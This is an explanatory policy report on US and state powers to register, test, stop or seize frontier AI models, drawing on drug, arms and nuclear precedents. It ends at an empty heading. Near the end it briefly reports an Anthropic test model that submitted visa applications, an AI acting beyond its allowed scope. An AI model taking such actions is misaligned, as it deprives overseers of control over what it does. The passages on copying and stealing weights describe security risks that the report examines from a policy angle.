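# Government powers to register, inspect or take AI systems, and the precedents from nuclear, pharmaceutical and export-controlled technology

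## What a government could demand, and what it would receive

Governments claim special powers over technologies that can do great harm. They license nuclear reactors, inspect drug factories, restrict the export of certain machines and, in wartime, direct what private plants produce. Since 2023 legislators and officials in several countries have tried to apply similar powers to frontier models, the general-purpose AI systems that are among the most capable. Private companies, usually called developers, build most of these systems and keep them on their own or rented computers. An AI system consists of several quite different things, which partly determines how far a government's power over it reaches.

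### The parts of an AI system

The most valuable part of an AI system is a file of numbers called the weights. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a study from a Washington think tank, explains that they scale signals inside a neural network and so determine how an input becomes an output. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bipartisan bill of 23 July, would put a similar definition into federal law and create audits, emergency stop orders and a register of developers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the cost of producing a closed model, one whose weights the developer keeps to itself, at hundreds of millions of dollars.

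The code that trains and runs a model is separate from its weights. People write code and read it, so it has some claim to protection as speech. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, expect the First Amendment to protect a model's algorithms but probably not its weights, and they place hardware outside its scope. The training data are also separate. A developer needs them to build the model but not to run it.

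Most users reach the model through an interface, sending text to the developer's servers and receiving text back, while the weights stay on the servers. In law this looks like a service, which the provider can withdraw from one customer or from everybody. The servers are in data centres that often belong to someone else. *CloakLM* (2026), a technical paper on guarding models against theft, describes models running on rented processors in shared buildings across many locations. An order addressed to the developer may therefore not apply to the owner of the building and the chips.

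*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, notes that building a large model takes many teams and leaves many people with access to its weights. Those staff also have the knowledge needed to build the next model, and a government could lose that knowledge if they resigned.

### The demands, from mildest to most severe

Registration is the least demanding of these powers. The developer tells the state that it or its model exists and files a set of required facts, but it doesn't need permission for anything and hands over no part of the model itself. In *AI Model Registries*, McKernon, Glasser and colleagues (2024) propose entries that give the model's size, the computation used to train it (which laws commonly use to decide who must file), the provenance of its data and the results of the developer's tests. Even a bare entry has a legal use. They point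 out that a company register identifies an agent who can accept court papers, so the state knows whom to sue.

In an examination before release, government testers try out the model. They need access, usually through an interface, but do not need to hold the weights. President Trump's Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), invites developers to give such access for up to 30 days before they release a model to other "trusted partners". This arrangement is formally voluntary. If the law forbids release until the testers approve, the examination is a form of licensing.

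Inspection goes further than registration, to premises, records and the people who keep them. In the US programme for dangerous pathogens and toxins, laboratories register and declare which agents they handle and who has access to them. Inspections then confirm the declarations, and key individuals undergo background checks, as McKernon and colleagues describe. An inspector of an AI developer might want security logs, unpublished test results, or a model that the company uses internally and has no plan to sell.

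A stop order restricts a developer's training, release or internal use of a system, but the state receives nothing from it. California's vetoed bill S.B. 1047 contained a shutdown duty. In an analysis running to June 2026, CSIS found that none of the newer bills it compared in California, Illinois, Michigan and New York had kept one. The idea returned to the House in July after a cyber incident involving OpenAI, as Baeza Garcia (2026) reported in *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a developer's activity if there were an imminent catastrophic risk, according to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026).

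Compelled supply requires a developer to provide its model to the state on terms the developer would otherwise refuse, as the Pentagon threatened to require of Anthropic in early 2026. Seizure is the most extreme demand, in which the state takes a copy of the weights, the model, or the whole company. People tend to call all of this nationalization. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* recommends asking instead about custody, release authority, access controls and ultimate decision rights. This is sound advice, because a state could hold any one of these without the others. "Surrender" is similarly ambiguous, since it can mean that the state gets the use of a model, a copy of its weights, or title to it.

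The ranking is rough. An order to supply the army ranks as more severe than a ban on sales because it forces the company to work for the government, but a developer with one product might prefer a paid order to an indefinite ban.

### Three separate questions

People debating these demands often conflate three questions: whether a statute grants the power, whether the constitution permits its use, and whether officials could carry out the demand.

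In the United States, the first question is whether a statute authorizes the demand, because the president cannot create a licensing system alone. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* predicts that courts would quickly block a mandatory permit process without a plausible basis in statute, and Ball and Frazier (2026), in *Kicking the Tires*, had concluded in May that the administration lacked authority to mandate vetting. Section 3(c) of the executive order disclaims any mandatory licensing. Older statutes can sometimes be read to cover a narrower demand. When the Commerce Department used export controls in June 2026 to make Anthropic cut off foreign users, Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, called the legal authority plausible, while a blog essay in the Harvard Law Review found those rules a strained fit. The same question arises under the Defense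 Production Act of 1950, which lets the president direct private industry for national defense. LawAI, a legal research institute, writes that the answer "depends entirely on what the government is demanding".

A clear statute can still fail on constitutional grounds. Mark and Scher think that if Congress passed a law classifying AI research as secret, courts would treat it as a prior restraint, meaning a ban on speech before it occurs, which US law presumes invalid. They expect a licensing scheme for model releases to survive, even if models count as speech. That forecast is uncertain because no settled precedent covers model weights. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers their status unclear and would build speech protections into any licensing regime regardless. In other cases the constitution allows the government to act but requires it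 to pay compensation, as when it takes private property.

A government needs people, equipment and time to use its powers over AI. In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, jhallard, writing as a former engineer at a frontier developer, assumes that a sufficiently motivated state will rewrite the law, and asks whether it could do anything useful with what it took. Limited capacity can also weaken milder powers. A post titled *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office* doubts that the bill does enough to set up the body that would enforce it, and Mark and Scher worry that ordinary rulemaking is too slow for the pace of AI development.

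A government can also get what it wants before anyone has settled the legal questions. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that President Trump has built "the functional equivalent of a licensing regime" without explicit authority from Congress. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) pointed out that the administration had still not published the framework behind it as of October 2026.

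### Uranium, a drug factory and a file

The precedents for these powers come mostly from dual-use technology, which has civilian uses but can also serve military or criminal purposes. Uranium, for example, fuels both power stations and bombs. An AI model that helps design a drug may also help design a pathogen or automate a cyberattack, according to *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025). A state that wants the benefits of such technology cannot ban it outright, so it controls who holds it and how they use it.

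That kind of control works better on some objects than on others.

| Property | Enriched uranium | Drug factory | Weights file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scarcity | High: few plants can make it | Moderate: equipment is on the market, approved plants are fewer | High for the first copy, close to none afterwards |
| Visibility | Plants, shipments and stocks that inspectors can measure | A fixed address, with batches to sample | Low for the file, higher for the data centre that runs it |
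| Ease of copying | None: a kilogram exists once | Slow and costly: a second plant needs building, equipping and approval | Minutes |
| Dependence on skilled staff | High, for enrichment and for weapons | High, for every batch | High for training the next model, lower for running this one |

The difference in visibility affects inspection the most. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025), a paper on coordination failures, argues that nuclear facilities and flows of material give inspectors physical targets, whereas developers can conceal training runs and copy weights instantly. This overstates the difference a little, because the largest training runs need many specialised chips. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, and several of the proposals it covers would treat the chip supply as the counterpart of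 fissile material. Critics of the comparison object that AI is digital, hard to detect, useful across the whole economy and largely in private hands. Hatz accepts these differences but still finds the comparison useful, partly because it can show that a nuclear policy would fail for AI.

The value of a drug factory, like that of an AI developer but unlike that of uranium, lies in a process that skilled people keep running. An official can stop production by closing the factory, but confiscating it does not by itself produce any medicine. A weights file falls between the factory and uranium. Given suitable hardware and code, it will keep working without the people who made it, but it will not improve.

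### How fast a model copies

A model with 1 trillion parameters, each stored in 2 bytes, takes up 2 terabytes (16 trillion bits) and fits on a portable drive. A link that carries 10 gigabits per second can transfer it in about 27 minutes. If the developer limits its servers' outgoing traffic to 10 megabits per second, the same transfer takes eighteen and a half days, which gives security staff some chance of noticing. To run the copy, the recipient needs software that matches the model's architecture and at least 25 AI chips working together, if each chip has 80 gigabytes of memory.

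A developer that surrenders its weights may therefore still have a copy. The government gains a working model, and the developer loses only its exclusive possession. That is enough if the government wants a tool for the army. To stop anyone else from running the model, it must also have every other copy deleted, including backups, modified versions and copies on rented machines abroad, and it has no reliable way to confirm that none survives. Khawam (2026) writes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control of weights once they are public. An order against the developer cannot recover them after that.

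The state's own copy of a model's weights can also leak. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* identified no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, but cited research suggesting that AI data centres may not withstand the most capable attackers. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends keeping weights in very few places and warns that security good enough to resist the strongest states could take many years to build. Each copy in a ministry or on a military network would add another place to secure.

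A government is not necessarily a weaker custodian than a company, however. It has classified intelligence about attackers that companies lack, and *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) argues that developers face threats from states that no company can handle alone. Some of the paper's authors work for a firm that sells AI security services, a conflict of interest that the paper discloses. Its list of the ten most important projects includes a tamper-resistant hardware module to hold model weights. If such a module worked, it would make a model somewhat more like uranium, an object in a known place that its holder could use but not easily duplicate.

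### Why governments want these powers, and who objects

One reason for the government to intervene is the risk of theft. Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) argue in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* that Washington must treat the security of frontier developers as a national responsibility rather than leave it to private business decisions. Another reason is lack of information. McKernon and colleagues complained in 2024 that governments had to rely on whatever developers chose to tell them. The danger became more concrete in April 2026, when Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model, which could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities by itself. According to CSIS, that episode prompted an otherwise deregulatory White House to consider government review before release. Waiting for a disaster is also risky. Mark and Scher note that the United States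 created its aviation regulator in response to a 1956 mid-air collision over the Grand Canyon, but they doubt that a disaster with advanced AI would leave the same room to learn.

Developers worry about expense, delay and exposing their secrets. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports industry pushback against the FRONTIER Act's audits and data-sharing duties. But not all developers resist regulation. OpenAI openly favoured licensing in 2023, and according to Just Security one of its executives said in 2026 that the company would press for mandatory evaluations. The same Just Security essay suggests a self-interested motive, since large firms that help write the rules can use them to keep smaller rivals out.

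Other opponents worry more about what officials would do with the power. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, expects any regulatory choke point to become a political tool for whichever administration inherits it. The Brennan Center (2026), which works on civil liberties, called the June ban on foreign users chaotic and feared it previewed how the administration would regulate. RUSI, a defence institute in London, saw the same events in *Gatekeeping the Frontier* as quietly removing decisions about access from open politics.

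These critics want different remedies. The Center for American Progress objects to a president controlling releases secretly and without a statute, so legislation with published standards and a right of appeal would address much of its complaint. The R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) opposes central political control of AI even if Congress has voted for it, so such legislation would not resolve its objection.

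## Requiring registration: who must file, and what

A company that registers needs nobody's permission, so officials have very little to decide. This is why registration meets less opposition than licensing, and why a register is only worth having if someone uses it. The United States has long kept registers of drug makers and arms makers, which it uses for different purposes.

### How drug and arms makers register

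Under section 510 of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act (21 U.S.C. 360), anyone who starts operating a drug factory in the United States must immediately register it with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and renew the registration between October and December every year. The registration includes the owner's name, a contact, and the address and unique identifier of each establishment. Foreign factories that export to the United States must also register and name a US agent. Companies must also list every drug they make for sale, include its labelling, and update the list each June and December. Since 2020 they have also had to report each year how much of each drug they made.

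The FDA uses this register to plan factory inspections and, in a shortage or recall, can look up which plants make the affected drug. Registration is not official approval, and FDA rules treat it as misbranding for a company to suggest otherwise. To enforce the duty to register, the law treats a drug from an unregistered factory as misbranded, even if nothing is wrong with the drug. Shipping it is a crime, and officials can refuse it at the border.

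A register can be complete and still fail because of a clerical error. In 2008 investigators linked dozens of American deaths to contaminated heparin, a blood thinner. The FDA had never inspected the Chinese plant that supplied the active ingredient, because its staff had confused it with one with a similar name. A 2012 law added a unique identifier for each drug plant to the registration requirements.

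The arms register, set out in part 122 of the State Department's arms-traffic regulations (22 CFR 122), mostly records who owns and runs a company. A firm must register if it makes or exports defence articles even once, and a manufacturer must register even if it never exports. It must renew its registration each year, pay a fee that starts at $3,000, name its directors and senior officers, certify whether any of them has been indicted for or convicted of certain crimes, and disclose foreign ownership or control. It must report most changes to these facts within five days and give 60 days' notice before any sale of the company to a foreign buyer.

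The regulations describe this register as mainly a way to tell the government who is in the business. A company also generally has to register before it can obtain an export licence. The State Department does not publish the list. Wilful violations of the underlying statute carry up to 20 years in prison.

An AI registration rule modeled on part 122 would need to rewrite its exemptions. Part 122 exempts companies that produce only unclassified technical data, and a developer whose main product is a set of model weights could argue that it qualifies. It also exempts companies that build articles solely for research, an exemption that a developer that has released nothing could claim.

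### The developer, the model, the training run or the chips

Developers are the easiest of the four things an AI register could list, because there are few of them and they have offices and bank accounts. But a list of developers would not show what each one has built.

McKernon and colleagues propose that developers register each model before releasing it to the public. To limit paperwork, developers could group related models into families and keep full information only on the most capable. The weakness of tying the deadline to public release is that a company would never have to register a model it uses only internally.

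Registering the training run solves that problem, since the duty begins before the model exists, but the filings are uncertain because developers change their plans and abandon runs. Registering the chips puts the duty on the owners of data centres, and an inspector can count the chips they hold. Most large clusters also do work unrelated to frontier models, so a chip register collects many entries of little interest. American legislators have mostly avoided this approach. According to CSIS, California's vetoed S.B. 1047 put duties on computing providers as well as developers, while the laws that California and New York later passed apply only to developers.

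### The reporting duty of 2023

The federal government has tried once to require AI developers to file reports. Section 4.2 of President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, told the Commerce Department to collect them from companies that were developing, or intended to develop, models trained with more than 10^26 operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10^23. Companies had to describe their current and planned training, state who owned and held the weights and how they protected them, and report the results of safety tests.

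The order also required anyone who acquired or held a large computing cluster to report its location and total computing power. A cluster counted if its machines sat in one data centre, had fast links between them and could in theory perform 10^20 operations per second. That is equivalent to about 100,000 chips that each perform 10^15 operations per second. At 40 percent of its maximum speed, such a cluster would perform 10^26 operations in 29 days.

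The authority came from section 705 of the Defense Production Act, part of title VII, which lets the president obtain information by regulation, subpoena or other means. A person who wilfully refuses faces a fine of up to $10,000 or a year in prison. The Commerce Department had long used the section to survey defence suppliers. Critics doubted that it covered continuous reporting by an industry that sells mostly to civilians, but no developer challenged the requirement in court.

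After a pilot survey, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control agency, proposed a permanent rule in September 2024. Each quarter, a company would tell BIS whether it had carried out a covered training run or acquired a covered cluster, or planned to within six months. BIS would then send questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer. BIS expected the rule to cover no more than 15 companies. President Trump revoked the executive order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, and BIS never made the rule final. The statute behind it had not changed, so the legal question remained open. The revocation also gave later drafters a reason to put their registers into legislation, which a new president cannot revoke alone.

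### The arithmetic of a threshold

The figure of 10^26 remained influential after the order ended, and CSIS traces the high thresholds in the state bills to it. A developer or an official can estimate whether a model exceeds a threshold by multiplying the number of parameters by the number of training tokens, then by six, which gives the approximate training computation. Tokens are the short fragments of text that a model processes. For each token, the network performs roughly two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition, and calculating how to correct the parameters takes about four more.

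Many large models use only some of their parameters for any given token, so the calculation counts only the active ones. Take a model with 500 billion active parameters and 40 trillion tokens of training data:

6 × (5 × 10^11) × (4 × 10^13) = 1.2 × 10^26 operations

This model is 20 percent over the threshold. With 30 trillion tokens, the total would be 9 × 10^25, and the developer would not have to file. But developers keep training a model after this first stage, for instance by rewarding it for correct answers. If that work took another 1.5 × 10^25 operations, the total would be 1.05 × 10^26, and the model trained on less data would also qualify if the law counts the later work, as the New York and federal texts do.

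Officials can roughly check the developer's figure against records of chip use and electricity, since the 1.2 × 10^26 operations would occupy the 100,000-chip cluster described above for about 35 days. A developer can also work out whether a model will cross a computation threshold before training starts, when nobody yet knows what the model will be able to do. But the threshold is a poor measure of danger because it counts only what went into the model.

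Where a government sets the threshold determines how many companies must register. In October 2023, no publicly known model had reached the threshold of 10^26 operations. McKernon and colleagues similarly recommended in 2024 a threshold above the models then in use but low enough to cover the next generation. They note that European chemicals law has a much lower threshold, requiring registration of any substance that a company makes or imports in quantities above one tonne a year. A chemicals regulator therefore expects thousands of filers, compared with the handful expected for the AI registers.

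### What the states require

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026 and requires filings but doesn't create a register. Its heavier duties apply to "large" developers, those with a model trained with more than 10^26 operations and annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework and a report with each new model, and regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from models they use internally. Any frontier developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger.

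*Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), describes California's law as meant to generate evidence about AI risks, with companies designing and disclosing their own safeguards and public bodies checking their claims. The report lists which companies the law should cover among the choices California still faces. Without a register, the state has to work that out from companies' public statements.

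New York goes further by requiring large developers to have a current disclosure statement before they may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. The requirement comes from a bill that rewrites the state's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* from 1 January 2027. Developers must file the statement with a new office in the Department of Financial Services, giving the company's names and addresses, three contacts and, if the company is privately held, everyone who owns 5 percent or more of it or did so in the past five years. A publicly traded company lists only holders of 50 percent or more, but federal securities law already requires investors to disclose stakes above 5 percent in listed companies, so the difference in ownership disclosure is smaller than it looks.

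Developers renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the facts change, and they share the cost of running the office. The office publishes a list of those who have filed. A company that fails to file faces a penalty of $1,000 a day, after notice and a hearing. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, a full year of penalties would be less than 0.1 percent of that revenue. The act's other penalties run up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, but they apply to failures such as leaving an incident unreported or publishing a false statement about risk.

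Illinois's SB 315 has the same core requirement as the California and New York laws, a published safety framework with risk assessment and mitigation. CSIS highlights one difference, that Illinois also requires evaluation by an outside party, while the other two states leave it optional.

### The FRONTIER Act's register

The federal bill had three sponsors from each party when it was introduced in July, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026). Kelley's *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (2026) reports that in August one of the sponsors, Suhas Subramanyam, was pushing for a committee session in September to amend and vote on the bill, and wanted to add language on containing models. The bill has not become law, and in early September LegiScan's *US HB9925*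 (2026) still listed it as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee.

By 4 December Rep. Lori Trahan had produced a revised version. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, count it as one of three serious federal bills on frontier AI, and the least prescriptive. None of the three would override stronger state laws, whereas the July text would have displaced parts of the laws in California, New York and Illinois. The tiers and figures below come from the July text.

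That text sorts developers into three tiers. A frontier developer is any company that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations. It must publish a report on each model it deploys and notify the Commerce Department of a critical safety incident within 72 hours. A large frontier developer is one that has also taken in more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on developing AI over the past 36 months. It must also publish a safety framework, pay for a yearly independent audit and register. For a very large frontier developer, the thresholds rise to $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending, and the company must also hire a licensed verification organisation to assess it continuously.

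The registration clause closely follows New York's, with the same ownership disclosures and published list of filers, but companies must renew every year and the penalty is $10,000 a day. Ownership details go to the Commerce Department, and the bill requires it to publish only the developers' names. The clause is weaker than the arms register on foreign takeovers. A developer must update its statement by the day a model changes hands, while an arms maker must give two months' notice, which leaves time to object.

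The entry also contains much less than researchers have asked for, since it identifies a company and its owners but no models. McKernon and colleagues want it to list the amount of computation, the hardware, a general description of the architecture and the security around the weights, all of which a government would need to judge how far ahead a developer is. They would keep sensitive entries confidential. The bill's per-model reports instead cover matters such as intended uses, languages and the results of risk assessments, and companies may black out trade secrets.

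A company that does not file faces a penalty of $10,000 a day, or $3.65 million a year, which is about 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a firm at the bottom of the top tier. An injunction is the Attorney General's stronger remedy, because the bill bars an unregistered large developer from developing or operating a frontier model. McKernon and colleagues would instead fine companies a percentage of turnover and, more importantly, forbid other businesses to use an unregistered model. Drug law works in much the same way, which gives customers a reason to help the regulator enforce registration.

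### Three invented firms

Suppose three companies have each trained a model above the line.

| Firm | Training computation | Revenue over 36 months | AI spending over 36 months | Tier in the July text | Must register? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | 5 × 10^26 | $9 billion | $14 billion | Very large | Yes |
| Birch | 1.2 × 10^26 | $300 million | $2.4 billion | Large | Yes |
| Cedar | 2 × 10^26 | None | $3 billion | Frontier developer only | No |

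Alder sells a popular chatbot and would have to register almost anywhere. Birch is a younger company with one product. If its revenue comes in evenly, it earns $100 million a year, so New York would not require it to file. The federal bill would, because Birch's spending is high. The federal bill's test is therefore better than one based on revenue alone.

Cedar sells nothing. Investors fund its research, and it plans to release a model only when it has something far better than its rivals do. It has spent more than Birch and trained a larger model, but it doesn't have to register, because the bill counts a company as a large developer only if it meets both tests. It is also exempt from the audit and the regular summaries of internal risk, and it doesn't have to publish a report until it deploys a model. For now its only duty is to report incidents, so the Commerce Department might first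 learn what Cedar has built from a report that Cedar has lost control of it.

Safe Superintelligence, founded in 2024, is one such company. It raised billions of dollars before it had a product. The revenue test is presumably meant to protect small businesses and laboratories, but the spending test would exempt them on its own, and a company that has spent $1 billion on AI is not small. Drafters could close the gap by making either test enough to require registration, or by extending registration to the lowest tier. Filing a name, some addresses and a list of owners would be a very small burden for anyone who can afford 10^26 operations.

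The bill's definition of an affiliate creates a second loophole. The bill counts the revenue of a developer's affiliates, but it defines an affiliate as a company that controls another, or is controlled by it, "through an intermediary". Read literally, this leaves out a parent that owns the developer directly. A rich company could then train its models through a subsidiary with no revenue and keep the subsidiary off the register. A court might well refuse to read the clause that way. The New York State Legislature avoided the problem by writing "directly or indirectly".

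### How a register loses track

As training methods improve, models of a given ability can be trained with less computation and may fall below a fixed threshold. If the computation needed halved every year, a model equal to the one in the worked example would need only 6 × 10^25 operations a year later and would no longer be covered. The July text requires the responsible official to take advances in efficiency into account, but allows that official only to raise the thresholds. Raising them can exempt firms that no longer matter, but can't bring in a dangerous model that is already below the threshold. California's law requires its technology department to review the definitions every year from 2027 and recommend changes in either direction, though the legislature has to act on them.

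Distillation is a quicker way to stay under the threshold. A developer trains a small model on the answers of a large one, giving it much of the large model's ability for a fraction of the computation. This matters little if the same company made both models, since a register of developers already lists that company. But the register can miss an outsider who distils somebody else's model through its public interface. The version of RAISE that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 covered distilled models that cost more than $5 million in computation. The definition in the amending bill no longer mentions them.

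Drafters have dealt better with training that continues after the first run. Both the New York and the federal definitions add the computation for fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other substantial changes to that of the original run. This also closes the simplest way to stay under the threshold by splitting a run, in which one company trains a model to 6 × 10^25 operations and another takes it over and doubles the total. But the wording is unclear about a small firm that downloads a public model above the threshold and adjusts it over a weekend. It could be read to count all of the model's computation, which would make the firm a frontier developer with incident-reporting duties, or only the computation the firm itself used.

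Splitting a run in parallel is harder to catch because the definitions refer to a single original training run. Several groups could each train part of a system below the threshold and combine the parts afterwards. The cluster test in the 2023 order had a similar limit, since it covered only machines in one data centre.

The federal definition of a developer covers whoever trained a model, which leaves a gap when a model is sold. If Birch sells its model outright, Birch updates its entry, but the buyer has no duty to make one because it didn't train the model. A separate Illinois bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*, would avoid this gap by making whoever acquires all the rights in a model its legal developer. The clause wouldn't apply to someone who buys only a copy.

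Registries can also become inaccurate through simple neglect. Although the FDA's product list has had updates twice a year for decades, the health department's inspector general found in 2006 that thousands of drugs were missing from the agency's directory and tens of thousands of entries were out of date or wrong. AI models change faster than drugs do. McKernon and colleagues would have developers confirm or correct their entries twice a year, compared with once a year in the federal bill and once every two years in New York, although both also require an update when the registered facts change.

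An out-of-date entry at least gives officials a name and an address. If a company fails to file when required, officials would have to find it from other evidence, such as chip purchases or electricity use, which neither register collects.

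## Examination before release: voluntary review, mandatory testing and licensing

Officials can learn from a register that a model exists, but somebody has to test the model to find out what it can do, preferably before its release. A government can arrange this testing in three ways. Under voluntary review, developers choose whether to let officials test a model. Under mandatory testing, developers must give access, but they may release the model whatever the testers find. Under licensing, releasing a model is unlawful until officials approve it.

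The choice between voluntary review, mandatory testing and licensing matters most when an AI system does badly in testing. A reviewer or tester can only warn the developer and try to persuade it, while a licensing authority can refuse to allow the system's release. In late 2026 the United States has voluntary review for AI, bills in Congress that would make testing mandatory, and decades of experience in licensing drugs and reactors.

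### The testing agreements and the June order

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tests models under agreements with their developers. Anthropic and OpenAI signed the first agreements in August 2024, and CAISI has since renegotiated them to suit the Trump administration's priorities, as MeriTalk reported. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI reached new agreements in May 2026. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports more than 40 completed evaluations by then, including some of unreleased models. Developers often supply a version with its safeguards reduced or removed, because testers who get only refusals learn little about what someone who stole the model's weights could do with them.

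President Trump's Executive Order 14409, signed on 2 June 2026, added a second arrangement. It gave agencies 60 days to produce a classified test of how well a model can attack computer systems, and a voluntary framework for developers to share models with the government. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Under the Federal Register text, a developer can ask whether a model qualifies. The government has access to the model for 30 days before it goes to "trusted partners", whom the developer can help choose. The May draft had allowed up to 90 days, and some in the industry had pushed for 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR Group (2026).

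The order's test covers only cyber capabilities, so a model whose main dangers are biological could fall outside it. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the order also relies on existing appropriations and leaves unclear what resources the testers will have.

### GPT-5.6 and the unpublished framework

Officials began restricting a release before they had finished the framework. In late June two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to partners the government had approved. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a launch in advance. OpenAI agreed and sent officials the names of customers, on which they gave feedback, according to Roytburg and Nolan's *OpenAI agrees to stagger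 rollout of its most powerful model* (2026). About 20 companies had access at first.

CAISI then ran more tests while OpenAI kept technical staff in Washington to answer questions. The model went on general release on 9 July. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) reported that the administration had approved the release. A White House official disputed this, saying that "no such permission is required or granted".

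The White House's framework for evaluating AI models was nearly ready at the end of July. On 3 August the White House said it had met the deadline but would not disclose the contents (Axios, *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). The next day officials went through the framework with a group of companies, which agreed to the arrangement (Fortune, 2026). Even then, it was unclear whether the text was final (Forlini, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, 2026). The White House had still not published it in October.

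Outsiders know about the framework from people whom officials briefed. According to Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), it applies to closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either. During the review, the model stays in a high-security environment, with limits on employees' access and detailed logs of who uses it. Officials from several agencies share the work, and no single office is in charge. The framework leaves out open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. This is a large gap because nobody can withdraw weights once they are published. Mitchell (2026) reported in *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* that officials were considering adding these models.

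Keeping the test questions secret is easy to defend, since a developer could train a model to pass a published test. Secrecy is harder to justify for the rules on who must be told what, and by when. Officials have also told CAISI to pause its public reports on the models it reviews, according to a Wall Street Journal story cited in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

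### Whether a developer can refuse

On paper, a developer can decline the review and release its model the same day without penalty. But OpenAI accepted limits on GPT-5.6 only weeks after the Commerce Department had used export controls to force two Anthropic models off the market, so it had a recent example of the government using other powers against a developer. OpenAI called its decision voluntary but told customers that it didn't want such a process to become "the long-term default", Cybersecurity Dive reported.

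Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, calls the system "soft compliance" and thinks a company has no room to refuse once the White House decides that its model is a security risk (高, 2026, *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*). A source told Axios that the framework depends on companies wanting to stay in the government's "good graces", which Chinese developers have little reason to care about (*What Trump's AI framework means for China*, 2026). So the review is voluntary in law, but an American company with a valuable closed model would take a serious risk by refusing it.

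Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group in Washington, made a stronger claim in August. Its paper *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* states that the administration is "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". The claim is right about the criteria, since the threshold is classified and the framework's definitions are vague.

"Regularly preventing" overstates what has been reported. In the spring the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to offer a preview of its Mythos model to 70 more organisations. In June the Commerce Department acted against Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which were already on the market. Both returned after the company had strengthened their security. GPT-5.6 reached the public 13 days after its limited preview began. Google gave the government its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before release in July, and Forlini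 mentions no delay. These interventions were frequent for a government that disclaims any power to license, but they delayed or narrowed releases and did not permanently block any model. Because the reviews are secret, outsiders cannot rule out that a developer quietly dropped a model after one.

### The Clayton task force

In late September six developers signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" at the White House, with four points centred on independent audits and internal controls (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). In early October President Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a task force, the Super Intelligence Force. It adopted its charter on 15 October (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). That began a 120-day period, ending on 12 February 2027, for deciding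 how the government should handle the technology.

The task force's main decision so far has been to commission a report on AI risks from the president's science advisers. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, adds that Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary, is to build a system for developers to give early warning of breaches and other problems. The task force's first case involved an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. The task force's leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate late reports, but no new laws or rules were discussed at the first meeting.

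According to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026), Clayton may also let the industry set up its own standards body. Leading developers have proposed one modelled on FINRA, the industry-funded organisation that supervises American stockbrokers. On 3 December, Wasinger and Yang (2026) still described the task force's recommendations as forthcoming in *Trump’s Super Intelligence Force should build a last-resort defense*. Nothing the task force has announced changes the review of models before release.

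### Two bills that would compel testing

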